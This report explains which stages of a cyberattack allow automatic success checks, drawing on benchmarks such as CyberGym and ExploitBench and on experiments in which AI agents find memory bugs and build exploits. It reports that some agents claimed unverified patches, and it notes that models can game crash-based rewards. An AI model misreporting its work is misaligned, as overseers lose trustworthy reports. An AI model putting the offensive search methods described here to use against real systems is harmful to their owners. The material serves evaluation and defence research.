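# Which Stages of a Cyberattack Have Automatic Success Checks

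## What a success check is and why it matters to an attacker

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter a computer system without permission and read data, alter it, or stop the system from working. Attacks on organisations usually go through several stages. Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, published one description of these stages in 2011 under the name "kill chain". Many security teams now use ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE groups the methods by purpose into 15 "tactics", such as stealing passwords or moving through a network. It still revises the list, and its *Updates* (2026) record that the April edition split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", where the intruder tries to look like normal activity, and "Defense Impairment", where the intruder breaks the security tools.

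To compare success checks, this report divides a cyberattack into seven stages. Reconnaissance is collecting information about the target, such as which machines and software it runs and who has an account. Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw in that software that an outsider could misuse. Building an exploit means writing an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the attacker isn't allowed to do, such as run commands on someone else's machine. Initial access is using the exploit, or a stolen password, to gain a foothold in the real target. Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. Reaching the goal may mean copying files out, encrypting disks or moving money. Evasion, or staying undetected, is only loosely a stage, because it must continue for as long as the attacker interacts with the target. Not every attack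 includes all seven stages, since an attacker who buys a working password doesn't need to find a vulnerability or build an exploit.

After each attempt within a stage, the attacker wants to know whether it worked. A success check is an automatic test that determines this. Researchers call it an oracle, a term from software testing. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the idea with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that answer, the tester must know independently that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, which testers call the oracle problem.

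An automatic check can recognize a crash as a failure without knowing what the program is for, because a program that crashes has gone wrong whatever its purpose. Testers call this an implicit oracle. But if a web shop shows one customer another customer's invoice, the shop runs without any error, and only someone who knows its rules can tell that it broke one. This is an authorization flaw, one kind of logic flaw (a vulnerability in which the program runs normally but violates a rule specific to the application). The attacker may therefore see the result of a successful attack that a machine cannot recognize as a success.

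### Good and bad checks

A check can err in two directions. A false positive passes an attempt that failed, and a false negative rejects one that worked. For anybody who plans to try many times, false positives do more damage, and the reason is arithmetic. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct solution after *N* attempts, when the system picks at random among those that passed. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right, *t* the chance that the check passes a right attempt, and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. Then

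chance of success = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), with *a* = *tp* and *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Here *s* is the chance that an attempt passes the check, and *a* is the chance that it passes and is right. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, so the first factor is a ceiling on the chance of success. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and the check passes every right attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Ten attempts then give a 55% chance of success, compared with 65% with a perfect check. A hundred attempts give 69%, which is the ceiling, compared with almost 100% with a perfect check.

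*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) made a related point about programming problems. If accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty, repeated attempts soon bring diminishing and even negative returns, because the easy tasks are solved within a few attempts and false positives are more likely on the harder ones that remain. For an attacker, the penalty would be launching a broken exploit at a live target. False negatives do less harm. If a check rejects half of all correct attempts but never passes a wrong one, the maximum success rate is still 100%, though the attacker needs roughly twice as many tries.

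The speed and price of checking limit how many attempts an attacker can make. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) calculates that a system which succeeds 10% of the time needs 29 independent attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success, while a system that succeeds 2% of the time needs 149. The attacker pays for every failed attempt and every check. If each check takes a second, 149 checks take two and a half minutes, but if a person needs an hour for each, they take almost four working weeks. Cheap checking can also make the weaker system the less expensive choice. If checking is free and each of its attempts costs a tenth as much, the weaker system reaches the same 95% chance for about half the money.

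A success check is also more useful to an attacker if it works on a private copy of the target. An attacker can download an open-source program and crash it ten thousand times on their own machine without anyone noticing. Trying solutions this way before touching the real target is called offline search. An attacker can't do this with a company's network, because the network can't be downloaded along with its staff and alarm systems.

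### Developer, evaluator, attacker

Three parties use success checks on attack tasks, for different ends, and a check that serves one of them may be useless to another.

Developers use success checks to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a reward strengthens whatever led to success, so the developer needs an automatic way to assign rewards. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule of thumb that how easily AI can learn a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree. His main support for the rule is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But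 he notes that tasks which are hard to check rarely become popular benchmarks, so the sample favors his rule.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes such a check for one attack skill. The model receives a software project and the description of a known bug, and it must construct an input that triggers that bug. The developers build the program with a sanitizer, which stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory. Large projects written in C or C++ have dozens of crashes within reach, so the check must determine whether the model triggered the right one. Wrongly accepting or rejecting an input corrupts the training. A language model acting as judge gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. Xiaomi's developers settled on a simple rule that compares the type of memory error and the place in the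 code where the crash occurred, both taken from the sanitizer's report, with those of the known bug.

David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, gives a similar warning in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026). If every crash earns the same reward, a model can collect it by finding the easiest flaw over and over. The check has to match the skill the developer wants to teach. A crash is enough for an exercise in finding flaws, but an exercise in taking control of a program needs proof of control.

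How strict a check should be also depends on its use. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that tests AI-written code for security holes using two versions of the same check. The training version uses only crashes and fixed rules, and returns "uncertain" when they are inconclusive, because rewarding a false positive would reinforce the wrong behavior. When the system repairs code at run time, a language model decides the uncertain cases, since leaving them undecided would waste a round of repair.

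Evaluators use success checks to grade agents, and they have the advantage of building the target themselves, so they can plant the evidence. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, finds that most benchmarks grade the outcome and ignore the method, because an attack can take many unforeseen forms. For memory bugs, the proof is a sanitizer crash. For taking over a machine, it is usually a "flag", a secret string that an agent can read only after a successful attack, as in capture-the-flag exercises. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated networks, uses two checks for an attack on a database. Its grader tests whether the submitted input can read out a random string that the evaluators planted, then compares the vulnerable address with a reference answer, so that an agent gets no credit for a different flaw of the same type.

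A real attacker has no planted string or reference answer to check against, and often needs neither. The attacker's check is any signal from the attempt that the attacker can use to decide what to try next. Sergej Epp, in *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, argues that attackers get such signals automatically, because they can see whether the exploit worked or the stolen data arrived, while defenders have to build theirs. He imagines a network with a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The staff would find about ten real alarms among ten thousand false ones. The contrast is fair but limited, because the signals Epp lists only show what the attacker has gained. An intruder cannot use them to learn whether the attack has set off one of those ten real alarms.

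Even a mediocre check can improve what an attacking system delivers. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* recalls that in 2025 most people looking for bugs with AI just asked a chatbot to read a file and name the flaws, and that most of the resulting reports were worthless because nobody had tested them. Agents that receive feedback can correct themselves. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes an experiment that removed the verification stage from an AI agent for security testing. The agent attacked the same practice web shop ten times with the stage and ten times without it. The median share of reported findings that were genuine was 47% with the stage and 35% without it. The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model judged which findings were genuine, human review is still pending, and the results of the two sets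 of runs overlap. In a follow-up on two practice targets, the stage wrongly rejected about 6% of the true findings.

In a benchmark, an attacking agent can sometimes use the evaluator's check as its own. Yan notes that agents in benchmarks often submit their work to the grader and get immediate feedback. If they are allowed to try again, that feedback guides their search. No real target would provide it, so their scores can overstate how well they would do in a real attack.

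### Heelan's argument

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan applied these considerations to attacks in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He had just used two AI models to build exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and he concluded that parts of offensive security would soon be "industrialised". He means that an organisation's capacity for a task will depend on how many tokens it can spend (the units of text that models process and providers bill for), and no longer on how many hackers it employs.

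Heelan sets two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search the space of solutions by itself. This requires a working environment, suitable tools and a model capable enough to search more of the space when given more tokens. Second, the agent must be able to verify its solution with a check that is accurate, fast and free of human involvement. Building exploits meets both conditions. An exploit is meant to make a forbidden action possible, so the agent can run it and test whether that action now works.

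Heelan then adds a third consideration, which is whether an agent can solve a problem offline and apply the solution afterwards or must solve it while interacting with the real environment. In the real environment, a single wrong action may end the search for good, because the defenders notice the intruder, throw him out and perhaps expose the whole operation. Heelan puts vulnerability discovery and exploit development in the offline group, where he thinks spending tokens already produces results. Initial access through an exploit, lateral movement, keeping access and stealing data all require some search in the live network. He says his experiments provide less information about these tasks, though he would find it odd if they proved impossible to automate.

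Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineers, who keep large production systems running, as an indirect sign. Like intruders, they work where one bad command, such as deleting the production database, cannot be undone. If companies manage to sell agents that do this job with general-purpose models, he reasons, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work inside a network. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job.

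The line between his two groups is blurry. An attacker who knows which software the target runs can build and test the exploit offline, leaving only one live action for initial access. An attacker with good information could also rehearse lateral movement on a replica of the network. How much of a stage can move offline depends on how closely the copy matches the target.

Evidence on larger token budgets fits Heelan's conditions fairly well. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that results increasingly depend on how much compute a model may use during the test. Its evidence includes two sets of cyber evaluations. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag attack tasks, but did not improve meaningfully on BOTS, a defence benchmark in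 which the agent investigates security logs. One possible reason is that an agent recognises a flag when it finds one but cannot confirm a conclusion about a log in the same way, though the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. A success check also helps only if the model has enough basic ability to get near the answer. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise in testing AI agents, one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget.

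### Ten steps in a row

A check is more valuable in a longer attack, because the stages depend on each other. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). Suppose the attacker can now check the result of each step and try it up to three times, still with a 70% chance per try. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3^3). Each step therefore succeeds 97.3% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds about 76% of the time (0.973^10).

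The benefit depends on having checks between the steps. An attacker who can check for success only at the end, and who runs the whole attack three times, has an 8% chance of success. Reaching 76% would take about 50 complete runs, or 500 steps, while an attacker with a check at every step needs at most 30 steps. *POMA* (2026), a method for grading AI models on exploitation step by step, describes the underlying problem, which is that a wrong memory address or outdated leaked information silently corrupts everything that depends on it.

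The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, the tries are independent, the check is never wrong, and a failed try does no harm. Real attacks break all four assumptions to some degree.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tries are independent. Iyengar gives an example in which a model solved 27% of a set of mathematics problems on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it should have solved 96% within ten tries. The figure calculated from its measured success rates on the individual problems was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 however often it tried. The same could hold for the ten steps. If "70%" means that an agent always manages seven kinds of step out of ten and never manages the other three, retries don't help and the chain's success rate stays at 2.8%.

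Errors in the check and harm from failure can be calculated in the same way. If the check passes 10% of failed tries and the attacker unknowingly builds on them, the chain's chance of success drops from 76% to 54%. It also drops to 54% if the check is perfect but each failed try has a 10% risk of ending the operation, for example through detection, because in both cases one failure in ten is final. At a 50% risk, the chance is 14%. If every failure is final, it falls back to 2.8%, and the check is worthless because the attacker can't try again.

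Wei's rule applies when a developer trains a model and Heelan's conditions apply when an attacker uses one, but both suggest that AI systems should improve first at the stages of an attack where checks are accurate, fast and usable offline. These stages include finding memory-safety bugs (flaws that let a program read or write memory it should not touch) and building exploits from them. Progress on authorization flaws should come later, because they lack an accurate check even when the attacker has a private copy of the software. Progress on lateral movement and evasion should come later still, because much of the search has to happen on the target. This prediction is harder to test because evaluators need checks too, so the stages with good checks also have the most benchmarks, and progress elsewhere may go unmeasured. Fast, well-measured gains at a stage where attackers lack a usable check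 would count against the prediction, as would a long standstill at a stage where they have a good one.

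## Finding memory-safety bugs: the CyberGym benchmark

Programs store data in fixed-size blocks of memory called buffers. Languages such as C and C++ let a program read or write past the end of a buffer unless the programmer adds a check to prevent it. If that check is missing or wrong, the program has a memory-safety bug. For example, suppose a server lets clients test their connection by sending a word and its length, and then sends the word back. One client sends "hello" but gives its length as 50 letters. The server stores the word in a five-byte buffer and returns 50 bytes without comparing the two lengths. The last 45 bytes come from the memory next to the buffer, which could contain part of another user's password.

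The neighbouring memory belongs to the same program, so the operating system doesn't intervene, and the server moves on to the next client without crashing. A sanitizer exposes this kind of error. The developer switches it on when compiling the program (translating the source code into a form the machine can run), and the compiler inserts checks around memory operations. AddressSanitizer, one of the most widely used, also places a strip of forbidden memory around each buffer. When the server tries to read the sixth byte, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the type of error and where it occurred in the code. It can miss a stray read that jumps over the strip and lands in another valid buffer, but it seldom reports an error where there is none.

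An attacker can use the same tool in an offline search if the software is open-source. Without the source code, the attacker has to rely on ordinary crashes or on slower, less complete tools.

### How CyberGym grades an input

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses sanitizers to test AI agents. It contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *CyberGym*, 2026). The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs (fuzzing) and uses sanitizers to detect the resulting faults. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that triggered each bug and tests new versions of the project until that input no longer triggers the bug. The researchers could therefore find the change that fixed each bug and keep copies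 of the program from just before and just after that change.

The researchers chose memory bugs partly because industry reports attribute more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to them, and partly because sanitizers can confirm them reliably. *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for working on memory bugs. In the first version of *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 30.4% of the bugs are reads past the end of a buffer and another 19.0% are uses of memory that the program never filled with a value. Programs often survive both kinds of error, so without sanitizers many of these bugs might give no signal.

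The agent has to write a proof of concept, in this case an input file that triggers one particular bug. The typical project has about 390,000 lines of code, and the fix usually changes only seven of them. CyberGym has four difficulty levels, which differ in how much the agent is told about the bug beforehand. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on all four.

| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
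|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code of the unpatched program | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the bug, typically 24 words | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a trace showing where the program crashed on a known input | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code | 17.1% |

Level 1 is the standard test, and almost all published scores are from it. Level 3 resembles the days after a vendor releases a fix, when attackers can study the fix to find the bug and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

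An input passes if it triggers a sanitizer crash in the unpatched program but not in the patched one. At Level 1, the agent can test inputs only on the unpatched program, and it can revise them after seeing the output. Only the grader runs inputs on the patched program. CyberGym therefore has both an attacker's check, which any crash passes, and the grader's stricter check.

The second run rules out inputs that crash the program through some other bug, since those inputs would crash the patched version too. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed the patched program, in 60 projects. These are false positives only for the assigned task. An attacker looking for any way into the program would accept a different bug, and the first version of the benchmark reported crashes in the patched program as a separate kind of success.

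In 18 cases, the rule rejected an agent's correct answer because the developers' patch was incomplete and the program still crashed. The researchers replaced those patched versions with later ones that fixed the bug properly. The rule can also accept a wrong answer if the input triggers a neighbouring bug that the same patch happens to remove. Xiaomi's training check, which compares the type and location of the crash with those of the known bug, would probably catch many of these false positives.

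### From 12% to 97%

In the first tests, in 2025, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reproduced only 11.9% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 later reached 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length before acting. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026. On 26 August the security company TrendAI (2026) announced a score of 97%, nearly four points above the previous leader.

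The 97% score measures a whole system, so it is weaker evidence of what the model inside it can do. TrendAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, and reports that about 30% of its own proofs involved no call to a language model. Even so, the models themselves improved roughly fourfold in about a year.

Fuzzers had used sanitizers for years before this rise, yet Wang and colleagues cite a finding that fuzzing tools take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. Sanitizers made long automatic searches possible because they are accurate and take little compute, but finding bugs still required searching well, and the agents improved at that.

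Part of the difficulty is that a crash either happens or doesn't. This check meets most of Wei's conditions for a task that AI can learn easily, but it doesn't rank failed attempts by how close they came. Guessing can still work when the input is very short. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks where the known triggering input was under 10 bytes, but only 10% to 15% of those where it was over 100 bytes. Li and colleagues tried to provide the missing feedback with a system that tells the agent which conditions in the source code stopped its last input from reaching the bug. On another benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities, their agent solved up to 52.8% more tasks than the best competing agent with the same budget.

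One reason for caution about the highest scores is that CyberGym's bugs and fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no statistically significant difference, though the later groups were small. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 9.7% of 1,365 older bugs and 5.6% of 142 newer ones. The newest bug in the benchmark dates from April 2025, so the same comparison can't be made for any model whose training data run past that date.

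The other reason is that some of the remaining failures aren't the agent's fault. depthfirst traced some to mismatched sanitizer reports or to contradictions between a bug's description and its patch. The company concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. depthfirst sells security products and is developing its own evaluation, so it has some interest in retiring this one, but the problems it lists are plausible for a data set that researchers assembled largely by machine.

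At Level 1 the agent is also told roughly what to look for, so the task is closer to reproducing a bug than to finding one. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removes this help. The agent receives only the source code and the tools to build and run it, and must find a bug, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, and each attempt is limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

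OpenAI's GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of the tasks. In 65.9% it also wrote a patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, so it rarely failed to patch a crash it had triggered. But its patch also stopped the benchmark's intended crash in only 22.2% of the tasks. In most of the other successful cases, the agent had probably found and fixed a different bug, which Shi and colleagues count as a valid success. The higher success rate is more relevant to an attacker, who can use any exploitable bug, while the lower one is more relevant to a developer who needs a specific bug fixed.

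The experiment also gives some support to Heelan's claim that, with a good check, a larger budget brings more success. Without a spending limit, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 13.9% of an earlier set of 615 tasks in 30 minutes, 23.2% in an hour and 34.1% in 90 minutes, with no sign of levelling off. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept its $10 limit, levelled off at 10.6% after the first hour. Shi and colleagues report that simply starting again helped little, because the agent repeated similar mistakes and tasks that had failed once overwhelmingly failed again. When they gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, a second try raised its score from 34.1% to 41.2%. Retries of this kind are far from independent, and independence was the weakest assumption in the calculation of ten steps in a row.

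A more recent test, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), applies CyberGym's two-run rule to bugs that became known after CyberGym's collection ended, and gives the agent no description of them. In the table of 5 November 2026, a model listed as Wonder leads with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%. These scores combine 60 tasks in finding bugs with 56 in patching them, where the agent gets the crashing input from the start. Patching bugs was much easier than finding them in Shi and colleagues' results, so the combined score may overstate success at finding. Low scores are even harder to interpret because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra ranks 45th of 48 with 41.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, and a variant of it labelled "CVP" scored 74.6%.

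### Searching for bugs that nobody knows

In a benchmark, the evaluators know that a bug exists. In a search for unknown bugs, nobody has a patched version for comparison, so the two-run rule can't be used and the crash has to serve as the check. A crash is still a good filter for a model's claims. Shi and colleagues read 200 of Opus 4.5's attempts and saw agents announce a successful patch without having verified it. Such announcements don't affect a sanitizer's result, which depends only on what the program does.

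Wang and colleagues used this filter on the then-latest versions of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. They told the agents to look for any vulnerability and write an input that triggered it. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. The researchers examined the crashes by hand and confirmed 7 distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found four of the same vulnerabilities, so the total was 25. The researchers had to study 72 crashes and could ignore whatever the agents had suspected about the other programs.

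Companies have since run larger searches. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that OpenAI used a model specialised in security to examine the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and reported 948 potential issues. It also reported 81 "novel" vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Potential issues still need confirmation, so the 948 can't be compared with the 25 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues confirmed. Fernholz adds that such searches can leave defenders feeling overloaded. A crashing input helps them because they can run it and see the fault, whereas with only a written description of a suspected bug, they have to repeat the analysis.

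In some searches, models have done more than cause a crash. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a previously unknown memory bug that the model found in a widely used open-source database. The bug affected several release lines, including the latest, and the model built a working exploit for it.

### What a crash leaves open

A crash proves that the program misused memory when it processed a particular input, but not that an attacker could do more than stop the program. Turning a crash into control of the machine is a separate task.

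A crash also doesn't prove that an attacker could get the input to the vulnerable code. Fuzzing services usually test a library through a small program that passes data straight to one of its functions. A real application may reject the same data earlier or never call that function. depthfirst wants future benchmarks to test whether an agent can judge if an attacker could reach the vulnerable code, and to measure how many false alarms the agent raises for each confirmed issue.

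Several crashes may also have the same cause. Of the 759 inputs that crashed patched programs in CyberGym, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and nine previously unknown vulnerabilities caused these crashes. Where a program crashes doesn't reliably show what caused the crash. Li and colleagues describe a bug in the multimedia software GPAC where the program crashes while calculating the size of an object. The mistake happens earlier, when another function treats an object of one type as a different type. A tool that sorts crashes by location could count one mistake several times if it causes crashes in several places, or merge two unrelated mistakes that cause crashes in the same place.

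The disappearance of a crash is weak evidence that the bug is fixed. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University study that gave AI agents 112 real security bugs to repair. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but its patches passed the project maintainers' tests for the fix in only about 61%. In one PHP example, a patch raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke some calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Shi and colleagues also saw patches that guarded against the crash where the sanitizer had reported it without fixing the underlying defect, though they call these a small fraction.

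The largest gap is untested inputs. A sanitizer checks only the code that runs, and only while it runs, so a program that handles a million inputs without error may still fail on the next. A fault can also begin long before a sanitizer can detect it. Livshits's essay *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives the example of a bug in Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. The library first sets up a conversion and later applies it to an image's pixels. During set-up it should check that the pixel format and the colour profile have the same number of channels (a colour image might have three, for red, green and blue), but it skips this check for a special "any" format. A malicious file can therefore declare 13 channels where the library expects one.

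At this point the program has stored two numbers that contradict each other. Both are ordinary integers in valid memory, so the sanitizer reports nothing. It stops the program only later, when the library applies the conversion and tries to read 13 values from a buffer meant for a four-byte pixel. A fuzzer that creates the mismatch by chance gets no sign that it has found something interesting and is likely to abandon that path before reaching the crash. An AI agent that only reads the code can also miss the bug, because the comparison looks correct and the exception is in a different place from the faulty read.

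CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, tries to move the signal closer to the mistake. When its AI agent judges a piece of code safe, the agent must add the assumption behind that judgment to the program as a check, for instance that the two channel numbers are equal. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assumption, and gets credit for coming closer. In Little CMS, this check would stop the program during set-up, as soon as the numbers differed. The essay reports that CODE-AUGUR has found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and that developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

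The added checks are less trustworthy than a sanitizer because they rely on assumptions that a model has inferred from the code, which may be wrong. If an assumption is too strict, harmless inputs will violate it, and the agent has to spend time and money revising it. If the model has misunderstood what the code is for, the check will enforce that misunderstanding.

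## Building exploits and making them reliable: QuickJS, ExploitBench and ExploitGym

A crash doesn't show that an attacker can control the program, so an exploit developer picks an action that the target can't perform in normal use, runs the exploit, and checks whether the action happened. A web browser, for example, runs a page's JavaScript code in a component called a JavaScript engine. The engine lets the code do calculations and change the page, but not start other programs or open files on the user's disk. If opening a page starts another program, the page has broken out of those limits.

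This test requires no understanding of how the exploit works. Its weakness is that it assumes only an exploit could cause the action. If the program has an ordinary function for creating files, a new file on the disk doesn't show that the exploit worked.

### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

Heelan used a check of this kind in his QuickJS experiment. Some of his tasks called for an exploit that starts a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. His test script listened for network connections on the same machine, ran the exploit in QuickJS, and sent a command that would open a connection if a shell received it. In his set-up, QuickJS could not normally open connections or start other programs, so a connection meant that the exploit had worked.

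The bug was new. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had found it for Heelan, and nobody had published an exploit for other agents to copy. He gave it to agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six scenarios with different protections, constraints and goals. In some scenarios, the agent didn't know the initial layout of the program's memory or couldn't write fixed memory positions into the exploit. The goals included starting a shell, writing a file and connecting to a server the attacker controlled. The agents built more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

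Most scenarios took the agents less than an hour. Heelan ran each agent ten times and allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Only the hardest scenario needed more tokens. It required GPT-5.2 to write a given text to a given place on the disk, although Heelan had removed every QuickJS function for using files and had switched on a set of modern protections, one of which blocked shells. The successful run took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50, but Heelan estimates that the true cost was closer to $150 because he was running four agents in parallel. As the tasks got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and his budget ran out before this stopped working.

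Heelan cautions that QuickJS has roughly a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times simpler. He also notes that the agents got past the protections by using known flaws and gaps in how real systems apply them, rather than by finding a general way to defeat them. This takes little away from the result because, as he points out, human exploit developers work the same way. The difference in size is a more serious limitation, and Heelan wanted to see how models would do against V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

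### ExploitBench: a ladder of checks

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, May 2026) tested nine AI models on 41 known V8 bugs with all of the engine's usual protections switched on. V8 also runs in Microsoft's Edge browser and in much server software, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs. The agent receives a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it, the source code and debugging tools, but no crashing input. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

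Most exploitation benchmarks record only success or failure. Lee and Brumley divide the work into a ladder of 16 capabilities on five levels, each with its own automatic check. At the lowest level, the agent's input must make V8 run the code that the bug's patch changed. Next, the input must trigger the bug, which the grader tests by comparing unpatched and patched V8, much as CyberGym does.

At the third level, the exploit must read and write chosen locations inside the heap sandbox, an isolated region of memory where V8 keeps a web page's data. At the fourth level, it must reach the rest of the program's memory, outside the sandbox. At the top, it must redirect the program to an address the grader chooses and then run the attacker's own code.

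To check whether an exploit can read memory, the grader places a random number there, and the exploit must retrieve it. To check whether the exploit can run code, the grader generates a random name, and the exploit must give that name to the program's main thread (the sequence of instructions that runs the page's JavaScript). JavaScript has no command for this, so the right name shows that the exploit ran its own code. The grader runs each check three times, with new random values and a new memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three succeed. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which the agent had guessed or copied from an earlier run, and none of these submissions earned credit.

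For five of the models, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the model reached each level at least once in three attempts. It splits the top level in two.

| What the exploit achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the patched code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Controlled memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
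| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models stalled in two places. Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese models (GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7) could trigger some bugs but rarely or never got controlled access to memory. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 often got that access but then stayed inside the sandbox. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on public release, regularly finished the exploit by running its own code, and it usually did so once it was outside the sandbox. GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one bug when Lee and Brumley replaced their plain test program with Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. That run cost $17.80, while the average Mythos run cost $204.

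All nine models had the same checks, so the checks can't explain why one of them reached the top and the others didn't.

Some V8 bugs lack an early automatic check. They occur in the compiler that turns frequently used JavaScript into faster machine code while the page is running. These bugs produce wrong machine code, often without a crash, so neither a sanitizer nor a comparison of crashes detects them. No publicly available model gained controlled access to memory from these bugs, but Mythos Preview completed exploits for three of them. Lee and Brumley attribute the difficulty to having to work out how several stages of the compiler interact. The lack of an early check may also have contributed, but their experiment can't separate the two causes.

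ExploitBench lets agents submit work to the grader any number of times and see which capabilities they have demonstrated. Yan's warning about borrowed feedback applies less here than in most benchmarks, because V8 is open-source and a real attacker could build similar checks on a private copy. But the attacker would first have to devise the checks, and Lee and Brumley needed about 1,000 lines of code to add theirs to V8.

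Lee and Brumley think more turns would not have helped the models that stalled, because many attempts stalled with plenty of budget left. They add that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their own figures contradict this. In its successful attempts, Mythos Preview had its first controlled access to memory after about 40 turns, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. A larger budget might therefore help more than they suggest, at least for a model still making progress when its turns run out.

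### From 18 bugs to a perfect score

Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a result given in both *Path to Astra* (2026) and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web (2026) reports a score of 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text of OpenAI's September post gives no ExploitBench score for Sol.

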